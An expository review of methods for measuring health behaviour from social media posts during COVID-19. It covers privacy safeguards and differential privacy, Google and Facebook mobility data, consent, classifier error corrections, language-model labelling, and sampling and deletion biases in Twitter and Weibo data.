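Secure environments let researchers analyse unaltered posts on a server that the platform or a public body controls. This makes the research slower but not less accurate. Meta wants the Board to confirm that secure environments, together with export limits and the removal of names, can count as appropriate safeguards under the GDPR. If the Board agrees, researchers working in them should find it easier to show that they comply.

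Removing deleted posts reduces the record of the past. Under the GDPR, researchers may refuse an erasure request if it would seriously impair the research, but a single request would hardly impair a study of 400,000 tweets, so a team should usually expect to comply. Platform contracts can be stricter than the law, because TikTok's 30-day rule applies even if no user has asked for erasure. Two teams that collect posts about the same week at different times will therefore get different counts, and neither can reproduce the other's. A team can limit the damage by calculating its counts soon after collection and keeping only those, but it then cannot recalculate them.

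### Differential privacy

Setting a minimum count for published figures does not stop people from learning about an individual by comparing two figures. Suppose a health department reports that 41 people in a village posted about being ill, then corrects the figure to 40 the next day because one resident has deleted an account. Both figures are well above a minimum of 10, but anyone who knows who deleted the account can tell that this person had posted about being ill.

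Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each published figure. Aktay, Bavadekar and colleagues (2020), in *Google COVID-19 Community Mobility Reports*, define it as follows. Take any two datasets, D₁ and D₂, that differ only in one user's data for one day. A randomised procedure A is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[A(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D₂) ∈ S]

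The left side is the probability of getting a result in S with that person's data, and the right side is the upper limit on it, based on the probability without their data. The rule also applies with the datasets swapped. At ε (epsilon) = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so one person's data can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. A smaller ε gives stronger protection but requires more noise.

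The usual method for counts is the Laplace mechanism. The data holder takes the true count c and adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. The spread of the noise depends on the most that one person can change the count. If each person counts once, this is 1, and the probability density of publishing the value y is

(ε/2) × e^(−ε|y − c|)

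Adding or removing one person changes c by 1. The distance |y − c| then changes by at most 1, so the density changes by at most a factor of e^ε, as the definition requires.

The standard deviation of this noise is √2/ε. At ε = 0.1 it is about 14, whatever the size of the count.

| Place | True count | Privacy noise | Noise as share of count | Chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village | 40 | 14 | 35% | 6 |
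| Town | 200 | 14 | 7% | 14 |
| City | 4,000 | 14 | 0.35% | 63 |

The last column shows how much the count would vary from week to week by chance alone if people posted independently of one another (roughly the square root of the count). In the city, chance variation is much larger than the privacy noise, so the protection barely affects forecasts, but in the village the noise is more than twice the chance variation. Forecasters also care about the change between two weeks, which contains the noise of both. If the true village count rises from 40 to 60, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 20, as large as the rise.

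Totals are more accurate when the data holder adds noise after summing the counts than before. If a forecaster sums 100 noisy village counts of 40, the total is about 4,000 with noise of 141, or 3.5%. If the data holder sums the counts first and adds noise once, the noise is 0.35%.

Each additional figure weakens the protection, because the ε values add up for anyone included in more than one figure. A user who appears in seven daily counts, each with ε = 0.1, has a total ε of 0.7 for the week. If a platform wanted to publish counts of five behaviours and keep the total at 0.1 for someone who appears in all of them, each count would have an ε of 0.02 and noise of 71. A health department should therefore decide which few figures it needs before it asks for data.

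### How Google and Facebook protected their mobility data

Google began publishing its Community Mobility Reports on 2 April 2020. They showed, with a delay of about two days, how visits to workplaces, shops, parks and other places had changed since January. They included only users who had switched on Location History, which is off by default. Aktay and colleagues describe the privacy protection in enough detail to show what was lost by using it.

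For counts of visits, Google used ε = 0.11 for countries and states, which gives noise of about 13 people. For counties, where counts are smaller, it used ε = 0.22, which halved the noise and made the figures more useful but gave residents weaker protection. Google limited each user to four combinations of place and category a day at each geographic level, so the total ε for visits could reach 1.76 a day across all three levels. The figures for homes and workplaces add 0.44 each, bringing the total to 2.64. With that total, a result could in theory be 14 times as likely with a person's data as without them, compared with 10.5% more likely in the example above. Few users would have come near this limit, and the calculation leaves out the hiding effect of all the other data. But the guarantee covers only one day at a time, so it protects what a person did on a single day better than a habit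 that lasts for months.

Google then removed figures for areas under 3 km² and for groups with fewer than 100 users. It also withheld any percentage change that had at least a 5% chance of being wrong by more than 10 percentage points. This last rule was probably the strictest for small places. By a rough calculation, a county where visits had not changed would have needed between 170 and 350 visitors a day in a category to pass it.

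Google released other data in the same way. Bavadekar, Dai and colleagues (2020) protected each user's daily symptom searches with ε = 1.68 in *Google COVID-19 Search Trends Symptoms Dataset*. *Google COVID-19 Vaccination Search Insights* (2021) describes the anonymisation of a similar dataset on vaccine searches. Google also gave some researchers a dataset of trips between places. *Examining COVID-19 Forecasting using Spatio-Temporal Graph Neural Networks* (2020), which used that dataset, gives ε = 0.66 for each published figure and a minimum of 100 users. The two ε values are not directly comparable, because the first applies to a person's whole day of searches and the second to a single figure.

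Facebook protected privacy in the maps it gave to researchers mainly by setting minimum counts. Shepherd, Atherden and colleagues (2021), in *Domestic and international mobility trends in the United Kingdom*, used the maps to follow movement in Britain from March 2020 to March 2021. Facebook divided the country into square tiles and the day into three eight-hour periods, and assigned each user to the tile where they had spent most of that period. It withheld any tile or journey with fewer than 10 users, and any international route with fewer than 1,000 a day. The data covered 6% to 9% of the population in each period, so 10 users represented roughly 110 to 170 residents. Researchers could see the counts but publish only relative changes.

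The data were good enough to show the effect of national rules. Travel distances and the number of journeys fell in each lockdown, most in the first. Movement in central London differed from that in the rest of the country, and Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland sometimes differed from England. The team's analyses supported the British government's pandemic work, which had begun with little information on compliance.

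Local detail was harder to obtain. The tiles for journeys were about 9.6 km across at the equator (about 6 km in London), larger than many London boroughs, so the team had to divide central London into six equal areas that did not match any council's boundaries. The data could not show contact between people either. Facebook calculated how often users from different regions were in the same small tile within the same five minutes, but these tiles are several hundred metres wide, and the figure does not include where or when the users overlapped. Facebook also recorded more users during the first lockdown than later in the year, but this reflected a change in app use, so the raw counts could not be used to measure changes in the population.

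These limits affect social media forecasts indirectly, because researchers use mobility data as ground truth for distancing. Where that data is noisy or missing, even a perfect forecast will seem to make errors. Forecasts for small places are therefore hard to validate, even with plenty of posts.

Facebook stopped updating its public movement maps in May 2022 and Google stopped its mobility reports that October, although the old figures remained available. Google has since moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices, which is better for privacy but would probably make the reports harder to restart in a new pandemic.

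### The dispute over consent

Most people whose posts end up in a health study never agreed to take part, and researchers disagree about whether their consent should be required. The case for going ahead without consent rests on speed and public benefit. Wehrli, Irrgang and colleagues (2024), several of whom work at Germany's national public health institute, argue in *The role of the (in)accessibility of social media data for infodemic management* that health agencies need posts to follow public concerns and to notice where reliable information is missing. Most of the reviews that Giancotti and colleagues examined reached positive conclusions about using social media to monitor disease. Public health also has a long tradition of collecting data without consent. In many countries, doctors must report certain infections whether or not the patient agrees.

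Forecasters also have a statistical reason not to rely on consent. People who agree to take part in research probably trust institutions more than those who refuse, and may follow health advice more closely. A forecast based only on their posts would tend to overestimate adherence. Data donation has the same weakness.

People who post publicly may not expect a government to analyse what they write. The EDPB notes in its draft on scraping that people are often unaware of it. The danger is greater when the posts describe illegal behaviour. During the lockdowns, visiting a friend could be an offence, so a collection of posts about such visits could contain admissions that the police might have wanted to see. Health authorities depend on people being candid, and users who learned of such a collection might stop posting about what they do, or start posting what they think the authorities want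 to read.

Publishing only totals addresses many privacy concerns, but a map of vaccine refusal by neighbourhood can still stigmatise everyone in an area without naming anyone. Individual consent would not solve this problem either, because the people who agreed would be deciding for their neighbours.

Ethics rules have not settled the matter. Giancotti and colleagues cite Charles-Smith and colleagues (2015), who found no ethical framework for using social media in public health surveillance, and Sinnenberg (2017), who found no universal policy on consent from Twitter users. Under the Board's draft on research, which covers the EU, researchers do not always need consent, but they should generally inform people and let them object. An ethics committee may still require consent to take part in a study where the GDPR does not.

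The strength of the cases for and against requiring consent depends on what researchers do with the posts. A team that counts posts by region each week and then discards them intrudes little on anyone's privacy, and asking for consent would make its forecast worse. The case for consent is much stronger when researchers follow the same people for months. The Twitter Social Mobility Index did this with the location tags of 3.8 million users. These users had chosen to share where they were when they tweeted, but few probably expected researchers to calculate how far they travelled each week.

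Restricting access does not necessarily protect users better. Wehrli and colleagues report, from interviews in 2022 and 2023, that few staff at public health agencies had direct access to tools for monitoring social media. Researchers working on COVID-19 mostly used Google's search data, followed by old collections of scraped tweets and ad hoc research in private Facebook groups. Members of those groups had more reason than most users to expect that health agencies were not reading their posts.

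## How are posts turned into a measure of behaviour?

To turn text or pictures from posts into a measure of behaviour, a team has to decide which posts count, sort them with a program, allow for the program's mistakes and compare the result with a record of what people did. Daughton and colleagues at Los Alamos took all of these steps and published their error rates.

### Labelling tweets by hand

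Three of the researchers read random samples of tweets and drew up six categories, such as social distancing, hygiene and vaccines, with 11 subcategories. They then trained three more annotators. Two annotators read each of the 7,278 tweets, and a third person or a group discussion settled any disagreement.

Only 2,202 of the tweets fitted any category, and some important behaviours hardly appeared. The annotators found 164 tweets about masks and other protective equipment, and 31 about hoarding. They found 1,494 about social distancing, partly because they defined it broadly. Three-quarters of these were about sheltering in place, which included remote work, recipes, hobbies, cancelled parties and jokes about a lockdown baby boom. People who post recipes during a lockdown may well be at home, but they aren't reporting that they are.

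### Precision, recall and F1

The team trained its classifiers on 85% of the labelled tweets and tested them on the other 15%. It mainly used logistic regression, which gives a weight to each word and short phrase in a tweet, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability that the tweet belongs to the category.

Accuracy, the share of tweets that a classifier sorts correctly, is a poor guide when a category is rare. A program that never marked any tweet as being about protective equipment would be right almost 98% of the time. Researchers therefore report three other scores:

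- Precision is the share of flagged posts that really belong to the category.
- Recall is the share of posts in the category that the classifier flags.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A classifier with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, although the ordinary average of the two is 0.55.

| Classifier (logistic regression) | Hand-labelled tweets in category | Precision | Recall | F1 |
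|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social distancing | 1,494 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Shelter-in-place only | 1,117 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Masks and other protective equipment | 164 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Hygiene | 94 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Symptom monitoring and testing | 315 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.28 |

The team also tried random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. These did about as well on distancing but scored only 0.18 on monitoring.

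The classifier did worse on some categories partly because they had few examples. The test set would have held about 14 hygiene tweets, so a recall of 0.29 means the classifier found about four. But it did much worse on monitoring than on masks, even though monitoring had almost twice as many examples. People probably describe symptoms and tests in more varied ways, whereas most tweets about masks contain the word "mask".

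The team kept only classifiers with an F1 of at least 0.6 and applied them to its 228 million tweets.

### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

Precision and recall can be used to correct a count. If the distancing classifier flags 1,000 tweets at a precision of 0.73, 730 of them are really about distancing. At a recall of 0.59, those 730 are 59% of all the distancing tweets, so the total is 730 / 0.59, or about 1,237. The correction therefore multiplies every count from this classifier by 1.237.

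The precision measured on the test set applies only while the share of tweets about distancing stays the same. In the labelled sample, that share was 20.5%, and the published scores imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 5.6% of the other tweets. If distancing tweets become rarer, the classifier has fewer tweets to flag correctly and slightly more to flag by mistake, so its precision falls.

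*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a detector had precisions of 100% and 91% on two datasets where true cases made up 100% and 82% of the items. On a third, where they made up 10.5%, its precision was 18%. The first two results alone would have suggested about 95%.

Daughton and colleagues used a different correction that weights each flagged tweet by the precision and each unflagged tweet by the share of unflagged tweets that are true posts. They repeated this on 100 resampled datasets to get confidence intervals. Weights fixed at their test values have the same weakness as the multiplier, because they also depend on the overall share of true posts.

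A third method, the Rogan–Gladen correction, uses recall and the false positive rate, which is the share of other posts that the classifier wrongly flags. If q is the share of posts flagged, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

true share = (q − f) / (r − f)

Neither r nor f depends on how common the category is. The following table applies all three corrections to the Los Alamos error rates.

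| True share of distancing tweets | Share flagged | Precision | Estimate: count × 1.237 | Estimate: fixed weights | Estimate: Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 36% | 10% | 15% | 5% |
| 20.5% | 17% | 73% | 20.5% | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| 40% | 27% | 87% | 33% | 27% | 40% |

With fixed weights, an eightfold rise in distancing tweets looks like less than a doubling. This matters because the number of tweets about distancing doubled when American states began to issue stay-at-home orders, and forecasters most need an accurate measure during such changes.

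The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that recall (r) and the false positive rate (f) stay constant. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, argue that this is reasonable when people first hold an opinion and then choose words to express it, because the words typical of each opinion should stay the same even when the opinion becomes more common. If instead the wording determines the label, as when readers judge whether a review is helpful, it is more reasonable to assume that a given classifier score always corresponds to the same probability, though even this is not guaranteed. Wrongly assuming stable probabilities flattens changes in the trend, while wrongly assuming stable error rates can exaggerate them and even produce estimates of 0% or 100%. The choice matters less when the classifier is more accurate.

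Whether someone is writing about distancing seems closer to the first case. But the words people use can change during an outbreak, as new rules, symptoms and slang appear. If the false positive rate rose from 5.6% to 7% without the team noticing, a true share of 5% would appear as 7.4%. The error is largest for rare categories. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) therefore recommends checking mostly posts outside the category, because measuring a small false positive rate takes many of them.

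Collecting more posts does not reduce the error that comes from misclassifying them. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) estimated shares from 17.7 million classified tweets. The margin of error was about ±0.02 percentage points from sampling alone, and about ±2.5 points with the classifier's mistakes included.

A safer approach is to keep labelling some posts by hand. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists several methods that combine a small hand-labelled sample with machine labels for the rest. In the simplest, the team compares the two sets of labels on the sample and adds the average difference to the machine's total. Replacing the machine's labels with human ones in the sample is not enough, because the machine's errors remain in all the other posts. According to *Large Language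 Model Hacking* (2025), one such method, design-based supervised learning, remains valid however biased the machine labels are, as long as the team knows each post's chance of being chosen for hand-labelling. Labelling a fresh sample by hand every week would also deal with changes in language.

With a weak classifier, most of the estimate's precision comes from the hand-labelled sample. At the Los Alamos error rates, 500 hand-labelled tweets would estimate a share of 20.5% to within about 3.5 points, and adding machine labels for millions of tweets would narrow that to about 3.1 points. Machine labels are more useful for comparing states or days, for which nobody could label enough tweets by hand, but researchers then have to assume that the classifier's error rates are the same across those states or days.

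### Posts about one's own behaviour

Tweets counted as personal if users described their own conduct or something they had seen, including other people's behaviour, such as nobody in a shop wearing a mask. Few tweets were personal, so even a perfect classifier for tweets about distancing would mostly find commentary.

Even people found it hard to tell whether a tweet was personal. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of annotators scored only 0.41 to 0.44 on this question, compared with 0.77 to 0.82 on a tweet's category. Searching for "I" or "we" misses many personal tweets, because users often leave the pronoun out ("Went to the store today"). The classifier for personal tweets had a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.50. If its errors were independent of the distancing classifier's, the two together would find only about 30% of personal tweets about distancing.

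Few posts about vaccination report the user's own behaviour. Rasul and colleagues (2025), in *From digital traces to public vaccination behaviors*, sampled 375,000 English tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, posted between September 2020 and October 2021. About 9.8% mentioned the user's own vaccination or a decision or appointment to have one, while 71% shared information. Another 2.1% expressed an intention to get vaccinated, and 1.0% an intention to refuse.

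### Comparing the measure with behaviour

Daughton and colleagues compared the distancing tweets with phone data from Descartes Labs. The company measured the farthest each phone travelled from its starting point each day, then compared each state's median with the median in late February and early March 2020. The team used only tweets with a location tag, counted them by week and left out weeks with fewer than 50.

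The correlation between the tweets and how far people travelled averaged –0.42 across states, so the tweets accounted for about 18% of the week-to-week variation in movement (the square of 0.42). The correlation was weaker in Arkansas, New Mexico and Rhode Island, possibly because they had fewer tweets. The correlation between the tweets and confirmed COVID-19 cases averaged –0.08, close to zero.

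None of the corrections in the table above would change these correlations, because each one only rescales the flagged share and shifts it up or down. A good correlation therefore shows that a measure tends to rise and fall at the right times, but not that its level is right.

The tweets usually peaked within 20 days of the lowest mobility. In most states they peaked after mobility reached its lowest point, but the order is not entirely certain because the paper also places the lowest mobility mostly in April and the peak in tweets most often in March.

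Personal tweets did not help measure distancing, since their share hardly changed while movement fell sharply. But for vaccination, Oh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between the monthly number of tweets about users' own vaccinations and the number of doses given in the United States, and both peaked in April 2021. The correlation is based on only about 13 months of data, and almost any measure that rose with the vaccine rollout would have shown some correlation. However, tweets that shared information about vaccines did not correlate with doses, which suggests that separating personal reports from the rest was worthwhile.

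The behaviours themselves probably explain the difference. A vaccination happens on a particular day, and many people posted about theirs, whereas staying at home goes on for weeks and gives people little reason to post. Stated intentions did not correlate with doses either. Positive and negative intentions rose and fell together (a correlation of 0.77), so both probably reflected how much people were talking about vaccines.

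### Measuring masks in photographs

Photographs can show behaviour that people don't write about. *COVID-19 Mask Usage and Social Distancing in Social Media Images* (Singh, Mehan and colleagues, 2022) analysed 2.04 million public Instagram posts from February to May 2020, each tagged with one of six American cities. One program located the faces in each picture, a second marked the jaw, and a neural network that the team had trained on 18,110 faces classified the jaw as masked or unmasked. To measure distancing, the team tracked the share of all posts that showed groups, which fell from 8.05% to 4.65% after the week in which lockdowns began.

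The network correctly classified 98% of the faces in a test set where half were masked. In the city photographs, it classified 13.94% of about 1.67 million faces as masked. As with tweets, the share of flagged faces that are really masked depends on how common masks are. If the network misclassified 2% of both masked and unmasked faces, and only 1% of people in photographs wore masks, it would flag about 3% of faces as masked, and about two-thirds of those would be unmasked.

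The city figures suggest that the real error was larger. Over the whole period, 18% of the faces in Boston counted as masked, and the share rose by 5.6 percentage points between February and May. If it rose steadily, the February figure must have been at least 12%, at a time when few people in Boston wore masks. Some of the faces counted as masked were probably covered by hands or scarves, or came from stock pictures. The training data may have added to the error. Its masked faces came from Google and Instagram and its unmasked ones from a face recognition dataset, so the network could have learned to detect differences between the sources as well as masks.

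The trend in the share of faces wearing masks is more believable than the level, because a constant error would leave the trend roughly intact. The share rose in all six cities. After mask mandates, it rose by 7.4 percentage points in Minneapolis and 3.0 in Boston, while New York's rise of 1.0 could have been chance. The team notes that mask use might have grown without the mandates.

Singh and colleagues also estimated how well masks fitted from how much of the nose and mouth area each one covered. In posts about the Black Lives Matter protests in New York and Minneapolis, only about 35% of masks covered at least 80% of that area. Text posts would rarely include this information. But people choose which pictures to post, and they may take a mask off for the camera or put one on to make a point. The team compared its results with case counts, not with an independent record of mask use in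 the same cities.

### What language models have changed

Until recently, each new category needed its own hand-labelled training set. A language model can sort posts from written instructions alone (zero-shot labelling) or from instructions with a few examples (few-shot labelling). In an early comparison on attitudes to vaccination, *Use of large language models as a scalable approach* (Espinosa and Salathé, 2024) found that few-shot prompting of the strongest models worked best and that the alternatives risked substantial misclassification. In a new outbreak, a team could start sorting posts the day it writes its definitions.

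*A Bayesian latent class analysis approach* (Denis-Robichaud, Carabin and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most careful test on pandemic behaviour. It compares GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with two older tools, a keyword filter for topics and a neural network for opinions. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini Canadian tweets from 2020 and 2021 without training it, and five paid online workers labelled the same tweets.

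Most tests treat human labels as the truth, but these workers often disagreed, especially about opinions. The researchers therefore used a method from medicine for cases where no diagnostic test is perfect. It treats each tweet's true label as unknown and estimates it, along with every judge's error rates, from how all the judges agree and disagree. The method works better with two groups of tweets in which the true share of each label differs, so the team used tweets from one period before vaccines were widely available and one after.

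| What the program had to identify | Older tool (F1) | GPT-4o-mini (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets about vaccination | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Tweets about masks | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Tweets about social distancing | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Support for health measures | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Opposition to health measures | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Neutral tweets | 0.56 | 0.71 |

For topics, the language model was only slightly better than a list of keywords. Its score of 0.68 for distancing is close to the 0.66 that Daughton and colleagues achieved in 2021 with a much simpler program, though on different tweets. The gain was larger for opinions, but the scores were still modest. The model wrongly marked about 16% of the tweets that didn't oppose health measures as opposing them. If 5% of tweets expressed opposition, more than 80% of those it flagged would be mistakes.

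A model can understand a post and still score poorly if it judges something different from the human coders. *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Tools With Human Coding* (Hutchinson, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4 and four older tools with human coders on Australian tweets and news items about health measures. The two human coders reached a kappa of 0.75 on tweets, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and every tool scored below 0.5 against them. But the coders judged the attitude to the health measure, so they counted criticism of anti-vaccine campaigners as positive. Sentiment tools mostly judge tone, and an angry tweet about unmasked passengers is negative in tone but supports masks. GPT-4 did better at summarising themes. A researcher rated 13 of its 20 summaries as closely matching the human analysis and the other seven as partly matching it.

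Models also make different kinds of mistakes. *Large Language Models' Varying Accuracy in Recognizing Risk-Promoting and Health-Supporting Sentiments* (2025) tested models on one set of messages about heated tobacco products. A GPT model agreed with human coders about 73% of the time and mostly erred by calling messages neutral. A Llama model, from Meta, agreed about 83% of the time but more often confused risk-promoting messages with health-supporting ones. The second kind of error is worse for a measure of vaccine refusal, because it counts people who refuse as people who accept, or the reverse.

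Hand-labelled examples still help. Oh and colleagues labelled 4,000 tweets and used 3,200 to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini, adjusting the model itself to the task. On the remaining 800, the fine-tuned model beat the larger GPT-4o on almost every score, although GPT-4o had the same instructions and examples in its prompt. Labelling a few thousand tweets is feasible during an outbreak, but it delays the first results.

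Researchers have also built models for public health in general. In *A suite of large language models for public health infoveillance*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen 2.5, an openly available Chinese model, on 96 labelling tasks from 30 earlier social media datasets. They released the new model, PH-LLM, in six sizes and tested it on 39 tasks in English, Chinese, Arabic and Indonesian, from datasets not used in its training. In the main comparison, no model was given examples in its prompt. The largest PH-LLM averaged 57.9% on the English tasks, compared with 50.7% for GPT-4o. On a set of tasks mostly in Arabic and Chinese, it averaged 61.4%, compared with 59.1% for GPT-4o. Most scores were F1, expressed as percentages.

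Scores varied widely between tasks. At telling personal stories from news, PH-LLM scored 91.2% and GPT-4o 89.9%. Daughton's annotators found a similar distinction very hard, although this dataset offered only those two options. At finding tweets in which individuals wrote about COVID-19 tests, PH-LLM scored 84.3% and GPT-4o 25.8%. That gap is probably due more to how each model interpreted the instructions, which Zhou and colleagues did not tune for any model, than to how well it understands tweets. PH-LLM scored only 41.7% at spotting claims that vaccines were unnecessary. Most of the 39 tasks concern opinions, misinformation, emotions or hate speech, so the average scores are weak evidence of how well the models identify what people did.

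All of these tests used models from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher. But people would still disagree about what a short post means, and better models still could not detect behaviour that nobody posted about. They may help most with telling personal reports from comment, a difficulty that limited the Los Alamos study, and with languages for which no team has labelled training data.

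A team that relies on a commercial model also depends on the company that runs it. Oh and colleagues warn that results can differ between versions of GPT, so a mid-outbreak update could change the number of flagged posts even if behaviour had not changed. They also had to send the text of the tweets to OpenAI, which could be difficult under European law if the posts reveal information about people's health. A team can run an open model such as PH-LLM on its own computers and keep the same version throughout, but it still has to recheck the error rates as the language of the posts changes.

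## How can a small or partial sample of posts be used?

A small sample of posts may be enough to follow a whole country, but is rarely enough to follow a single region. Suppose people write a million public posts on a platform each day, and 0.5% of them, or 5,000, mention wearing a mask. A random 1% sample holds about 50 of these. Chance makes such a count vary by roughly its square root, here 7, so the relative error is 14%. If the country has 50 states of equal size, the sample holds an average of one mask post per state, and on a typical day about 18 states have none. Adding up a week of national data gives 350 mask posts and an error of about 5%.

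| Sample | Posts about masks | Chance variation | Smallest rise that stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of posts, one state, one day | 1 | 100% | About fourfold |
| 1% of posts, whole country, one day | 50 | 14% | 40% |
| 1% of posts, whole country, one week | 350 | 5% | 15% |
| 10% of posts, whole country, one day | 500 | 4% | 13% |
| Every post about masks, one day | 5,000 | 1.4% | 4% |

The last column compares two periods of the same length. Both counts vary by chance, so the error in their difference is about 1.4 times the error in one count, and a rise has to be twice the error in the difference to be convincing. Weekly totals are steadier than daily ones but slower to show a change. In the District of Columbia, the share of people staying at home doubled within two weeks in March 2020, and a weekly series would have two or three figures for that period.

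Real samples are less informative than the table suggests. Only 1% to 2% of tweets carry a location, so at most one of the 50 daily posts could be assigned to a state. Posts are also not independent. Of the 114 million tweets that Wu, Rizoiu and Xie (2020) collected on one set of keywords for *Variation across Scales*, 64% were retweets. If the 350 weekly posts came in groups of five copies, they would be only as informative as 70 independent posts, and the error would be 12% instead of 5%.

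### Random samples and keyword streams

Before 2023, Twitter offered two free live streams. The sampled stream delivered about 1% of all tweets, whatever their subject. The filtered stream delivered all the tweets that matched a researcher's keywords, up to a limit of about 1% of all Twitter traffic. In practice the limit was 50 tweets a second, or 4.3 million a day.

For a rare subject, a keyword stream is far better than a random sample. In the example above, the limit would be 10,000 posts a day, so the stream would deliver all 5,000 posts about masks. However, if a new mandate pushed the number to 20,000, the stream would deliver only 10,000, and the forecaster would miss the full increase when that information is most needed.

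Tweets about COVID-19 soon exceeded the limit. *The link between reported cases of COVID-19 and the Infodemic Risk Index* reports that one stream using seven keywords reached it on 25 February 2020 and then delivered about 4 million tweets a day. *The Shapes of the Fourth Estate During the Pandemic* (2023) estimates that people posted about 25 million such tweets a day in March, so a single stream would have collected about one in six. *The voice of few, the opinions of many* estimates that a similar stream collected about 40%, probably because its estimate covers several months, including some with fewer tweets.

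Wu and colleagues measured what such a stream misses. They tracked 25 keywords connected with cyberbullying for two weeks in 2019, with a single stream and with eight streams that split up the keywords and languages. The eight streams caught almost all the matching tweets, while the single stream caught 52.7%. The single stream's coverage ranged from 41% to 78% depending on the hour, because it lost the most tweets when people were tweeting most. In a second dataset, of tweets with links to YouTube, it caught a smaller share of Japanese and Korean tweets than of others, because people in Japan and Korea tweeted heavily in the same evening hours.

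Whenever Twitter withheld tweets, it also sent a message with a running total of how many, and these totals were almost exactly right. A team could therefore work out how many tweets matched from a single stream, but not what the missing ones were about. To estimate how many were about masks, it would have to assume that the missing tweets resembled those it had collected in the same hour. Correcting hour by hour is safer than correcting a whole day at once, because people may write about different things at midday and in the evening.

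Daughton and colleagues used an archive collected from a keyword stream. They describe it as a 1% sample of tweets containing the keywords, but the limit was 1% of all tweets, so the archive probably held a larger share of the matching ones. *Tracking Social Media Discourse About the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Chen, Lerman and Ferrara, 2020) describes how the archive was built. It grew by about 1 million tweets a day in mid-March 2020, which would be about 4% of the 25 million, and by about 2 million a day between early May and mid-July. The faster collection alone could have doubled a raw count of tweets about distancing, so it was sensible of Daughton's team to use the share of tweets instead.

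The share of tweets on a topic also depends on the keyword list, which Chen and colleagues kept extending. Between 13 and 19 March they added "SocialDistancing", "lockdown", "shelteringinplace" and "stayathome". Tweets that used these words without naming the virus then entered the archive, which would have raised the share about distancing even if nobody had changed what they wrote. California issued its stay-at-home order on 19 March, so the new keywords may explain some of the doubling in distancing tweets that Daughton and colleagues found as such orders began. Chen and colleagues also searched for older tweets with each new keyword, but Twitter's free search went back only a week.

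A team can avoid the problem by applying one fixed list of keywords to the whole archive before calculating shares, but a fixed list misses new subjects. The list used in *The Shapes of the Fourth Estate During the Pandemic*, for example, never included "vaccine".

Twitter's free streams have closed, but quotas on the current research tools can also hide increases in the number of posts. A team that uses up Meta's weekly limit of 500,000 records gets the same total in a busy week as in an extremely busy one.

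### Deleted posts

Twitter did not allow researchers to share the text of tweets, so Chen and colleagues published only each tweet's identification number. Other teams had to use these numbers to request the tweets from Twitter, which worked only for tweets still online. Daughton and colleagues recovered 84% of them. A random loss of 16% would hardly matter, since it would increase the relative chance variation in a count by about 9%, but the loss could bias the results if the missing tweets differed from the rest.

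Elmas (2023), in *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies*, measured how many tweets become unavailable, using an archive that had saved 1% of tweets as users posted them. In October 2021 he tried to retrieve the same tweets from Twitter. Of 3.48 million random tweets from 2020, 61% were still available, compared with 70% of tweets about the iPhone and 15% of tweets about the QAnon conspiracy theory, after Twitter had suspended 70,000 accounts that promoted it. Tweets about COVID-19 survived slightly better than the random ones, but Elmas searched only for names of the disease, so the result is weak evidence about tweets arguing over masks or lockdowns.

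On the controversial subjects, the surviving tweets came from a more left-leaning group of users than the original tweets, mainly because Twitter had suspended accounts. Suspensions seem to have mattered less at the start of the pandemic. *Social Cybersecurity Chapter 13* (2020) reports that, of a million accounts that had tweeted about COVID-19, about 7% had gone, but Twitter had suspended only about 1%. Users had presumably deleted most of the others. A team that collects posts within weeks therefore mostly loses those that users chose to remove, and waiting a year adds those the platform has removed since.

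In the United States, where opposition to masks was strongest on the political right, late collection would probably make the public look more willing to wear them. If 20% of the original posts opposed masks, and 40% of these survive compared with 61% of the others, opposition falls to 14% of the surviving posts. A forecaster who fits a model to these old posts and then feeds it live ones, before any are removed, will see opposition rise from 14% to 20% even though opinion has not changed. Elmas recommends collecting posts in real time. A team that cannot do this for past outbreaks could at least count every post at the same age, for example 30 days after it appeared, in both old and new data.

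When Twitter closed its free API, many teams could no longer retrieve any tweets. O'Brien, Ganjigunta and Dhillon (2024), in *Wellness Influencer Responses to COVID-19 Vaccines on Social Media*, wanted to use a published set of 3,101 tweets that people had labelled by attitude to vaccination, but the set contained only tweet IDs and they could no longer retrieve the text. The team that made the set sent them a classifier already trained on the tweets.

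### Following a fixed set of users

Weibo never offered researchers an API on Twitter's scale, and its search page returns at most about 1,000 posts per query. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnosis on Social Media to Predict COVID-19*, got around this by choosing users instead of posts. They started with 5 million active users from their earlier research, added the accounts that these users followed or that followed them, and repeated this with the new accounts until they found no more. After they removed bots, the pool held 250 million accounts, equal to 48.4% of Weibo's monthly active users, although some of the accounts may have been inactive. The pool's mix of ages and sexes was similar to that in Weibo's own report on its users.

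The team then searched the pool's posts for 167 keywords and found about 15 million posts on COVID-19 from November 2019 to March 2020. Because it knew the pool's total number of posts each day, it could express every count as a rate per million posts. No platform limit capped the counts, and changes in who was in the sample could not cause a rise.

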